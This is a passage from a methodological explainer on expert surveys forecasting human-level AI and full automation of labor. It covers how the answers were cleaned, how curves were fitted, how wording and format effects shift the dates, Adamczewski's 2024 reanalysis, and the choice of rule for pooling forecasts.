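Before fitting any curves, an analyst has to decide what to do with answers that make no sense as they stand. The fullest account of these decisions comes from the 2023 round, in which people typed their answers into open boxes. For that round, Grace and colleagues applied the following rules:

| What the respondent typed | What the team did |
|---|---|
| A calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years | Subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000, which turns 2033 into 10 |
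| A number with a symbol, such as "10%" or "<20" | Kept the number: 10 or 20 |
| "Never" or "infinity" | Entered 100,000,000 years |
| Other text with no clear numerical meaning | Removed the answer |
| Probabilities that fall as time passes | Removed that set of answers |

A cumulative probability can't fall over time. Some people who gave falling probabilities had probably misunderstood the question and divided 100% between three periods. This mistake is visible if someone answers 20%, 50% and 30%, because the last number is lower than the one before, but not if the same person answers 20%, 30% and 50% to another question. This is presumably why, for the 196 participants who had given falling probabilities at least once, the team also removed any fixed-years answers that added up to 100%. Seven people had given such answers.

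The exact number of years entered for "never" hardly affects the fitted curve. Take a respondent who expects a 10% chance of HLMI in 10 years and a 50% chance in 50 years, and who writes "never" for 90%. The program tries to fit a gamma curve through 10% at year 10, 50% at year 50 and 90% at year 100,000,000. A curve that fits the two nearer points reaches practically 100% long before year 100,000,000, so it misses the third point by 10 percentage points. It would miss by the same amount if the team had entered ten million years or a billion. The program still returns this curve because every other curve fits the three points worse overall.

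The resulting curve passes 90% after about 145 years. The respondent wrote that the probability would never get that high, but the fitted curve counts them as expecting it to do so in the 2160s. Keeping "never" answers in the sample is better than leaving them out of the average, as Müller and Bostrom did, but the fitting can remove much of what the respondent meant.

Cleaning seems to have little overall effect. When the team corrected its code and improved the cleaning between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% date for HLMI from the 2022 answers moved from 2059 to 2060.

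### The aggregate-curve chart and its bootstrap band

Grace and colleagues presented the results in two kinds of chart. Their HLMI chart plots probability against years from 2016. A thick line shows the aggregate curve, and thin grey lines show the fitted curves of some randomly chosen respondents.

The chart also includes a LOESS line, which does not depend on the gamma formula. LOESS is a smoothing method that estimates the line's height at each year from the raw answers for nearby years, giving the closest ones the most weight. If the gamma formula had seriously distorted the aggregate, the two lines should differ noticeably. The comparison is only a rough check, because LOESS pools all the answers and ignores which three came from the same person.

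Around the aggregate curve runs a shaded band, a 95% confidence interval that the team calculated by bootstrapping. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples from the one that the researchers already have. For the HLMI curve it works like this:

1. Draw as many respondents at random from the sample as it contains, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some people will appear two or three times and others not at all.
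2. Average the curves of the people drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, which gives 10,000 slightly different aggregate curves.
4. For each year, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the heights. The band covers the rest.

Each draw selects a respondent with all three of their answers. Someone who gives an early 10% date will usually give an early 50% date too, so three answers from one person contain less information than three answers from three people. Drawing the answers separately would therefore make the band too narrow.

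The band is a poor measure of how much the respondents disagree. Disagreement about a given year is greatest when half of them put the probability at 0% and the other half at 100%, which gives a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The standard error of the average is then 50 points divided by the square root of the number of respondents, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side.

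| Respondents | Greatest half-width of the 95% band |
|---|---|
| 24 (the smallest group for any milestone in 2016) | about 20 points |
| 97 (FAOL in 2016) | about 10 points |
| 259 (HLMI in 2016) | about 6 points |
| 1,714 (HLMI in 2023) | about 2.4 points |

Even if half of the 259 respondents had given a probability of 0% and the other half 100%, the band would have extended only about 6 percentage points above and below the average. The real answers were less extreme, so the band is narrower. Between its 10% and 50% dates, the HLMI curve rises by roughly one point a year, so a 6-point difference shifts the date by five or six years, and by more where the curve is flatter.

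The band measures only sampling error. The bootstrap assumes that the people who answered are a fair sample of the population, and all 10,000 curves use the same questions, the same gamma formula and the same average. An error in any of these would shift all the curves together without widening the band.

### The milestone chart

Respondents also judged when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a bestselling novel. Thirty-two curves in one chart would be unreadable, so the team reduced each aggregate curve to a dot and a bar and showed a selection. The dot marks the 50% date, and the bar runs from the 25% date to the 75% date. For Dan and Eva's combined forecast, the dot would be at year 37 and the bar would run from about year 17 to year 84. The bar extends more than twice as far to the right of the dot as to the left,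 and half of the probability lies outside it.

The chart's title describes the dots as "median estimates", which could be misread as the middle respondent's answers. AI Impacts explains that each dot marks the median of the averaged distribution, the year in which the aggregate curve reaches 50%. The two can differ widely. One milestone was a program that could defeat the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played. The aggregate curve for this milestone reaches 50% after 17.6 years, but the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 8.5 years.

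The bars don't show sampling error, so a bar would look the same whether 24 or 2,400 people had produced the average. Between 24 and 52 people judged each milestone. Twenty-four judged whether a program could beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2, and an aggregate from so few people could change noticeably with different respondents.

The dots also come from different sets of questions, which makes it risky to compare them. "Math research" was one of the narrow tasks, and meant proving publishable theorems without help. "AI researcher" was an occupation, and respondents who judged it went on to consider the automation of all labor. The dot for "AI researcher" is far to the right of the one for "math research", but AI Impacts warns against concluding from this that AI research is harder to automate than mathematics. Its reason is that a whole occupation involves more than the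 single task that resembles it, so an occupation called "math researcher" should also come later than "math research".

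## The 2023 survey: different wordings, different dates

In 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the 2016 procedure with a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers, and randomly assigned each person a wording. Groups formed at random should hold much the same opinions, so any large difference between their answers must come from the questions. The estimated time until HLMI was twice as long in one format as in the other, and the group asked about FAOL gave a 50% date 69 years later than the group asked about HLMI.

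### Four groups of respondents

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one format for the whole questionnaire and either the HLMI or the FAOL question. More people received the HLMI question because the researchers set the size of each group by the importance of the question and the value of a larger sample.

| | Fixed-probabilities questions | Fixed-years questions |
|---|---|---|
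| HLMI (1,714 respondents) | Years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
| FAOL (774 respondents) | Years until the chance is 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |

In the HLMI row, 875 people answered in the first format and 837 in the second, for a total of 1,712, two fewer than the published total. The team removed unusable answers after randomly assigning people to the formats, so the groups would no longer be comparable if it had removed far more from one than from the other. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 38 or more.

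No respondent answered the same question in both formats, so the experiment shows how wording affects a group's answers but not which individuals would have answered differently in the other format.

### The raw answers

Adamczewski tabulates the answers as people typed them, before any curve fitting. The table gives the median, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
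|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10% to 95%) | |
| Chance within 50 years | | 10% (0% to 60%) |

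The HLMI column shows the effect of the question format. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities questions gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, or by 2043. In the other group, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, in 2063.

The milestone has a larger effect, as a comparison of the two columns shows. The median time until a 50% chance of arrival rises from 20 years for HLMI to 70 for FAOL, and the median chance of arrival within 20 years falls from 30% to 2%.

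Individuals within each group differ even more than the groups do. These individual differences partly cancel out in an average, but a wording that pushes everyone in the same direction also shifts the average, so both effects remain after the curves are fitted and averaged. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate curve for HLMI reaches 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. Using only one of the formats would have given a date seven years earlier or ten years later.

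The pooled curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. As in 2016, a minority accounts for the early 10% date. Among people who received the fixed-years questions, the mean chance of FAOL within 20 years was 12.3%, but the median was 2%.

### Why the format should make no difference

Suppose a respondent's beliefs form a definite cumulative probability curve F. A fixed-years question gives a year t and asks for the probability F(t). A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability p and asks for the year when F reaches p. Either way, the three answers give points on F, so a consistent person would produce the same curve in both formats, apart from small fitting errors.

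Dan, the imaginary respondent from the 2016 example, answered 5, 20 and 50 years, which are also the median HLMI answers from 2023. On his fitted curve, the chance of HLMI is 24% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40. The medians in the fixed-years group were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%.

The comparison at 20 years doesn't depend on the gamma formula. The median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, so at least half of the fixed-probabilities group put their 50% date at 20 years or sooner. If they were consistent, those people would also have given HLMI at least a 50% chance within 20 years. In any similar group, the median answer to the 20-year question should then have been at least 50%, but it was 30%.

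This gap is too large to be sampling error. The mean answer to the 20-year question was 34.7%, but the aggregate curve of the fixed-probabilities group passed 50% in year 17. With more than 800 people in each group, chance would rarely separate two such averages by more than about 5 percentage points.

For FAOL the raw medians conflict less. One group's median for a 10% chance was 40 years, while the fixed-years group's median for 50 years was a 10% chance. A smooth curve through the first group's three medians would reach nearly 20% by year 50, so the fixed-years group again expected a later arrival. But the fixed-years questions stop at 50 years, and most respondents thought FAOL unlikely by then, so their answers give little information about its 50% date.

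The effect also appears for familiar occupations, such as Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance of full automation by 2043 or sooner. By the same reasoning, about 85% of the fixed-years group should have put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more, but only about half did. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

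### Possible causes of the format effect

The numbers in a question may influence the answer. Someone asked for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely may assume that it will become that likely, and soon enough for a definite year to make sense. If the question instead asks for the chance of HLMI within 10 years, a doubtful person can enter a small number. This explanation is plausible but untested here, because every respondent to a given question saw the same years or the same probabilities. A survey that varied those numbers could test it.

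Some people also answered the fixed-years questions by dividing 100% between the three periods, a mistake that makes forecasts look later than they are. The cleaning rules catch only some of these answers. But this mistake can't be the main cause of the format effect, which was also large for the retail salesperson question. The median fixed-years answers to that question were 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073, and those two alone add up to more than 100%.

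Psychologists, including Peter Juslin and colleagues, have found that people who name a range that should contain some quantity with, say, 80% probability usually make it too narrow. People are much less overconfident when they judge how likely a given range is to contain the quantity. The fixed-probabilities format resembles the first task, since the 10% and 90% dates mark out an 80% range, while the fixed-years format resembles the second.

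This research may be a reason to distrust the spread of the fixed-probabilities answers, but it doesn't explain why they are earlier. A range that is too narrow has a 10% date that is too late and a 90% date that is too early, while its middle can stay where it was. In the 2023 answers, the 10% and 50% dates were 5 and 20 years away in the fixed-probabilities group, and 10 and 40 years away in the other. Both dates were therefore earlier in the fixed-probabilities group, although the 50% date was four times as far away as the 10% date in each group. Experiments on the width of ranges can't show which format gives more accurate dates for HLMI.

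### Why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job or any other. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. But respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys put it more than 60 years later, so the gap isn't an accident of one sample. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause.

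The two questions differed in several ways at once. Random assignment shows that these differences together changed the date, but not how much each one contributed. Other answers in the survey give some indirect evidence of their separate effects.

**The instruction about disruption.** Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those who answered about FAOL were free to allow for wars or economic collapse, which would make their dates later. The size of this effect has a limit. If q is the chance that no such disruption happens within 20 years, then

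P(FAOL within 20 years) ≥ q × P(HLMI within 20 years, given no disruption)

For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have had to think a major disruption of science within 20 years was at least 65% likely, based on the mean answers (12.3% and 34.7%), or at least 93% likely, based on the medians (2% and 30%). The calculation is rough because it combines answers from different people, but it is hard to believe that AI researchers were that pessimistic. The instruction probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

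Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and forecast its date. The HLMI question had no such introduction. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not, and someone who has just given a date for the hardest job they can think of can't consistently give an earlier one for FAOL.

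When Grace and colleagues order the milestones by their 50% dates, surgeon and AI researcher both come after HLMI. That makes little sense if HLMI includes every task, and it shows that part of the discrepancy was present before anyone considered all occupations together. It fits the idea that people are more cautious when they forecast a concrete, difficult job. Truck driver, at about 12 years, comes well before HLMI, so the word "occupation" doesn't delay every forecast.

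FAOL answers may also depend on which job people named as the last to be automated. Among fixed-probabilities respondents, the average 50% date was about 32 years nearer in 2023 than in 2022 for that job and about 38 years nearer for FAOL, but only about 12 years nearer for HLMI. The margins of error for the first two figures are so wide, however, that their similarity could be chance.

**Adoption mistaken for feasibility.** In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested, from their experience of testing the questions, that some people may have read FAOL as requiring employers to replace their workers. The journal version omits this suggestion. Both questions included the same instruction to ignore adoption, but "full automation of labor" sounds much more like a description of an economy than "high-level machine intelligence" does. The mistake is easy to make, and the RAND report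 by Sarma and colleagues describes FAOL in the same way. But respondents do not seem to have read every occupation question like this, because they gave truck driving an even chance within about 12 years, which would be a bold forecast for the actual replacement of drivers.

**Physical work.** The preprint also mentions that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including work with the hands. But the survey answers don't point to physical work as the main obstacle. If it were, manual jobs should come last, yet the 50% date for AI researcher, a desk job, is later than the one for surgeon. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to go, the five most common categories included no manual trade. They were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). AI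 researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own profession, but the FAOL date comes from those same beliefs.

The effect of the earlier questions about occupations is the best supported of these four explanations. Researchers could test it directly by asking the same questions before the HLMI question and seeing whether the HLMI date moves towards 2116.

The indirect method from 2016, which extrapolates from the progress that respondents had seen in their own area of AI, gives a median of 19 years until that area reaches human level. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The estimate should be somewhat too long, because 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% in the first. But it is weak evidence about either milestone, because a single area, such as speech recognition, could reach human level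 long before machines can do everything else.

### How far the threshold moves the date

Respondents may also differ in how literally they read "every" and "all". If people read "every task" as "nearly every task" but read "all occupations" literally, the two questions set different thresholds. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the same people gave dates for several thresholds, and their answers show how much such a difference can matter.

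The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. Machines had to perform them at least as well as a typical human, a lower standard than in the ESPAI questions. For some thresholds, respondents considered both a collection of narrow systems, each built for its own kind of task, and a single broad system that could do them all. The table shows the median number of years until each probability is reached.

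| Share of human tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90%, narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90%, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99%, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

With narrow systems, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks moves the 50% date from 25 to 50 years away. Requiring one broad system instead of many narrow ones adds at most 7.5 years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". The number of such answers rose with the threshold, from five for half of all tasks to six for 90% with narrow systems and 15 for 99%.

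The order of the questions may have exaggerated these differences. The questions appeared on successive pages, from the lowest threshold to the highest, so respondents could see the requirement rise and may have felt that each date should be clearly later than the one before. In the ESPAI, by contrast, people who answered about HLMI never saw the FAOL question.

Even so, the results make a loose reading of HLMI more plausible. For 99% of tasks, the date is 2068, fifty years from 2018. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI had given 2061 for every task, with a stricter standard of performance. The samples and methods differ, but if the 2016 respondents had taken "every" literally, one would expect their date to be the later of the two.

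The 2018 survey also includes a small test of question format. The median estimates were that machines could already do 21.5% of human tasks, and would be able to do 40% in 5 years and 60% in 10. A straight line between the last two figures passes 50% after about seven and a half years. When the same people were asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing half of all tasks, the median answer was 10 years away. The question with fixed years therefore produced the earlier date, the reverse of the ESPAI pattern. It asked for a share of tasks instead of a probability, so the two cases aren't fully alike, but the result is a reason not to assume that naming the years always makes forecasts later.

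The usual definition of AGI refers to "nearly all" work without giving a percentage. Someone who takes that to mean 90% would get 2043 from this survey's medians for narrow systems, while someone who takes it to mean 99% would get 2068.

### Whether to average the answers

Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because, as they explain in the preprint, they don't know which is more accurate. Any other weights would be arbitrary too. If one format produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late, the average will be closer to what respondents believe than at least one of the two. But nothing in the data shows that the errors have opposite signs. If respondents believe 2040, averaging makes the result worse, and if both formats produce dates that are too early, the average is too early as well.

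A deeper objection is that respondents may have no settled belief for the average to estimate. Adamczewski mentions that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. On this view, many respondents made up a forecast when they saw the question, and a third wording would have produced yet another date.

Several findings support the objection. Only 7.6% of participants had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues cite this figure to reassure readers that the survey had not mainly attracted people with strong views about the future of AI, but it also means that few respondents had carefully considered the date. They also cite an extreme example from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Participants who first saw the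 odds of some other unlikely events gave far lower estimates, and answers to the different versions of the question differed by almost six orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but still count the wording effects in their own survey as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts.

Adamczewski still defends averaging. He argues that science often combines measurements that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that a survey that reported every wording separately would be of little use. He also notes that the published analysis is inconsistent, because it pools the two formats but keeps HLMI and FAOL apart. His solution is to merge HLMI and FAOL as well, while keeping the separate results available.

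Unstable answers can still be used to compare groups that received the same wording. These comparisons are much more reliable than any single date, such as 2047, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. When Grace and colleagues tested whether HLMI forecasts had changed since 2022, they compared only people who had received the fixed-probabilities questions.

Pooling the two formats is a reasonable convention if the separate dates, 2040 and 2057, appear next to the combined one. The confidence band in the published chart reflects only sampling error, so it can't replace the separate dates. A different mix of the two formats would move the combined date by up to ten years, however many people took part.

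## The 2024 reanalysis: the same answers under other formulas

In December 2024, Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results from the respondents' original answers and got a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. He changed four choices in the analysis. The table lists them with his ratings of how much each matters and how sure he is that it is an improvement.

| Choice | Original analysis | Reanalysis | Impact | His confidence |
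|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for each respondent | Gamma | Curve through all three answers | Minimal | High |
| Pooling rule | Mean | Median | High | Very low |
| HLMI and FAOL | Separate | Merged | High | Moderate |
| Display of disagreement | Random sample of curves | Middle half of respondents shaded | High | Very high |

In the last two rows, "impact" means the effect on how readers understand the results. Adamczewski also rewrote the software, because the earlier analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that the new code is open source, so anyone can try other combinations of choices.

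### Fitting three answers with two parameters

The two-parameter gamma formula came close to matching Dan's answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. It fits much less closely when a person's 90% date is far later than their 50% date.

Suppose Finn answers 10, 20 and 150 years. He may think current methods will probably work soon, but that the wait will be long if they don't. The gamma curve through his first two points has k = 4.5 and θ = 4.8. It reaches 90% near year 35, 115 years earlier than his own answer.

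Least squares allows this because a probability can't exceed 100%. A curve that is too high at Finn's third point can therefore miss by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.01 to the sum of squared errors. Any gamma curve that comes closer to the third point adds more squared error at the other two points than it removes at the third.

Adamczewski prefers a different measure of error, the log loss:

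L = −Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the respondent's probability and qᵢ is the height of the fitted curve at the same point. If pᵢ is 90% and qᵢ approaches 100%, the second term grows without limit, so the program must now account for the third answer. The table compares the best gamma curve for Finn under each measure.

| | Finn's answer | Least squares (k = 4.5, θ = 4.8) | Log loss (k = 0.8, θ = 70) |
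|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Year 20 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| Year 150 | 90% | almost exactly 100% | 92% |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| Log loss | | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The argument for log loss is that equal differences in probability can reflect very unequal differences in belief. In Adamczewski's example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma distribution gave 99.98%. The difference is only 10 percentage points, but the odds are 777 times as high. He found that least squares fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly by this standard. In the worst examples he plots, the curve always misses the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one.

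Log loss has a drawback too, because it produces a curve for Finn that reaches 50% around year 35, although he said year 20. Someone who mainly wants the 50% date could reasonably prefer least squares. Neither measure fixes the underlying problem, which is that the gamma formula has too few parameters.

Adamczewski therefore replaced the gamma with what he calls flexible distributions, smooth curves that pass exactly through all three points. Their shape between and beyond the points is still an assumption. The algorithm is proprietary, so readers can't inspect it, but he published the fitted curves. He also tried other standard formulas, but even the generalized gamma, which has three parameters, did not match every set of three answers.

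None of these changes affected the aggregate curve much. This is surprising, because a single respondent's curve can be far off between the answers it is fitted to. In year 50, Finn's least-squares curve is at 99%, while a straight line between his last two answers is at 59%. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size in the same direction, the mean would be off by 6 percentage points. Adamczewski suggests the effect is small because most of the fits are acceptable, but says he does not fully understand why.

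### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The pooling rule matters more. It combines the heights of the individual curves into one number for each year. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by some year at 90%, 30% and 5%.

- The mean is (90 + 30 + 5) / 3, or about 42%.
- The median is the middle value, 30%.
- The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 9, 0.43 and 0.053. The cube root of their product is 0.59, and converting this back gives 0.59 / 1.59, or about 37%.

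With n respondents, the third rule, the geometric mean of odds, takes the nth root of the product of their odds. It is sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10% with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%. The mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who says 0.1% has good reasons for going so low, and a disadvantage if that person is overconfident.

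The rule fails on the survey data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the product zero however many people disagree. A probability of 100% has infinite odds, and if respondents give both answers for the same year, the result is undefined. Fitted curves cause a similar problem even when the respondent gave less extreme answers. Computers can store 10⁻¹⁸, but they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so they round very high probabilities to 100% sooner than they round very low ones to 0%.

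An analyst can avoid this by winsorizing the data, or replacing extreme values with a chosen limit, but the limit then largely determines the answer. If one respondent says 50% and another says 0%, raising the 0% to 10% gives a pooled probability of 25%. Raising it to 1% gives 9%, and raising it to 0.1% gives 3%. Adamczewski therefore rejects the method for a headline result. He found, however, that the plain mean of the HLMI and FAOL curves roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with limits of 10% and 90%. In that sense, the published analysis treats probabilities below 10% as 10% and those above 90% as 90%.

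The median doesn't have this problem, but it produces a steeper curve than the mean because it doesn't spread out to reflect disagreement among respondents. If 101 respondents were each certain of a different arrival year from 2030 to 2130, the mean would rise by about one percentage point a year for a century. The median would stay at 0% until 2080 and then jump to 100%, because the middle respondent is certain that HLMI will arrive that year.

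The real data show a milder version of this. For every milestone Adamczewski plotted, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves are very low, while a minority of high ones raise the mean. By 2080 and 2100, the curves have split into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a substantial minority of low ones lower the mean.

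Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability in each year or the median year for each probability. He suspected this was a theorem but had not found a proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) had already shown it under certain conditions. With an odd number of respondents, for example, if at least half of the curves are at 30% or higher in 2050, at least half of the respondents have a 30% date of 2050 or earlier, so both methods put the same point on the median curve.

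This property is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the median is more accurate, which is why his confidence is very low. The median also doesn't reflect large minorities. If 40% of respondents are certain that HLMI will arrive within a decade and 60% are certain that it won't, the median is 0% and the mean is 40%. Reporting a 0% chance in that case seems hard to justify.

Another rule takes the median of the curves' parameters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used it for a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. With gamma curves this can give odd results, because k and θ jointly determine each curve's dates. For example, three respondents with k of 10, 5 and 1.5 and θ of 10.1, 29.3 and 16.9 have 50% dates 98, 137 and 20 years away, so the median date is 98 years away. But a curve with the median k of 5 and the median θ of 16.9 reaches 50% after 79 years.

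### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Statisticians have studied a related choice for much longer. An analyst can average the probabilities for each year, as the ESPAI team did, or average the years for each probability. On a chart, the first method averages the curves vertically and the second averages them horizontally. The table applies both methods to the answers from Dan and Eva, whose dates are all four times as far away as his.

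| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 5 years | 20 years | 53 years |
| Eva | 20 years | 80 years | 211 years |
| Average of probabilities | 8 years | 37 years | 157 years |
| Average of years | 12 years | 50 years | 132 years |

Lichtendahl and colleagues proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the two combined distributions always have the same mean, about 63 years here, but that averaging the years (the quantiles) gives a narrower spread. When they tested both methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better.

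The case against averaging probabilities rests on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, because it is not confident enough. Suppose two people start from even odds on some event, and each then sees separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two estimates is still 80%.

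An average combines opinions but not the evidence behind them. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) call pooling the forecasters' information the theoretically optimal strategy, but it is rarely possible in practice. They also point out that averaging probabilities widens the combined forecast, which partly corrects the error when the individual forecasts are too narrow.

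Averaging quantiles does not guarantee calibration either. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that when the individual forecasts are realistic, this method is also underconfident, although it is better calibrated than averaging probabilities. When experts are overconfident, the narrower result can be a drawback. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions. In 28 of them, a statistical test would have rejected the claim that the averaged quantiles were accurate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites a case in which averaging quantiles worked better than averaging probabilities for combining forecasts with large biases.

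Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, conclude that the choice is an empirical question. They suggest averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and choosing the angle that would have worked best on past data. Similarly, *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes how weather forecasters can estimate the weight of each source from earlier forecasts and observations. There are no such data for HLMI, which nobody has yet observed and which can arrive only once.

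Most of these results also assume that forecasters are calibrated or independent. Hora and colleagues found that the median was better calibrated than the mean when experts were both calibrated and independent. AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same new models, so they are not independent, and nobody has shown that they are calibrated on dates decades away. The theory therefore shows how each rule changes the spread of a forecast, but it can't determine which spread is right for this survey.

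Averaging years does not work with the ESPAI answers because a huge number stands for "never". The mean answer for a 10% chance of FAOL is about 508,000 years. Economic forecasters never have to average in an infinite growth rate, so the method's success in their field is little reason to use it here.

### When to use which rule

A literature review by the research organization Epoch AI shows how a forecast's purpose can guide the choice. Epoch combined ten published timelines for AGI or transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did), mostly as they stood in 2022. Eight staff members rated how much they trusted each timeline, and Epoch weighted the timelines by their average ratings.

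Five of the timelines came from explicit models, such as Cotra's Biological Anchors. Epoch combined these with a weighted mean of probabilities. Its reasoning was that each model rests on different assumptions, so the overall probability is

P(AGI) = P(model 1 is right) × P(AGI if model 1 is right) + … + P(model n is right) × P(AGI if model n is right)

The other five were judgments by people who had already considered all the evidence they knew of, and Epoch combined them with the geometric mean of odds. One of the five, the 2022 ESPAI result, received a weight of 8%, the lowest in the group, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, received 40%.

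The models reached 50% in 2089 and the judgments in 2045. Since Epoch used a different rule for each group, the rules might seem to explain the gap. To check this, one can apply both rules to the probabilities and weights that Epoch lists:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, mean | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Models, geometric mean of odds | 6% | 24% | 51% |
| Judgments, mean | 24% | 57% | 85% |
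| Judgments, geometric mean of odds | 24% | 57% | 88% |

The rule changes the result by at most 5 percentage points, whereas the two groups differ by up to 37, so almost all of the gap comes from the forecasts. These figures differ slightly from Epoch's own totals, probably because Epoch pooled fitted gamma curves instead of the listed probabilities. Epoch warns that its totals for the models are very sensitive to the pooling method. The method probably matters most for dates in the distant future, since the models' combined 90% date is 3022.

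Epoch also recalculated Samotsvety's forecast by fitting a curve to each of eight members' answers and taking the geometric mean of their odds. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2043, slightly different from the team's own figures. The geometric mean works here because none of the eight curves was at exactly 0% or 100% in the years that matter.

It isn't clear which of Epoch's two categories survey respondents belong to. If they disagree about which picture of AI progress is right, they resemble competing models, and the mean is the natural choice. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean when someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. If one of the two is right and each is equally likely to be, the answer is 5.5%. If respondents instead have different evidence about the same question, the geometric mean of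 odds is easier to justify. Researchers who thought about the survey for a few minutes probably fit the first description better, which modestly favors the original method.

### Merging HLMI and FAOL

Adamczewski's other large change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He pooled all the individual curves before taking the median. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL respondents to give both wordings equal weight.

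| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, with median and flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row comes from Adamczewski's summary table. Elsewhere in the same report he gives 2116 for the 50% date, as Grace and colleagues do, and he doesn't explain the difference.

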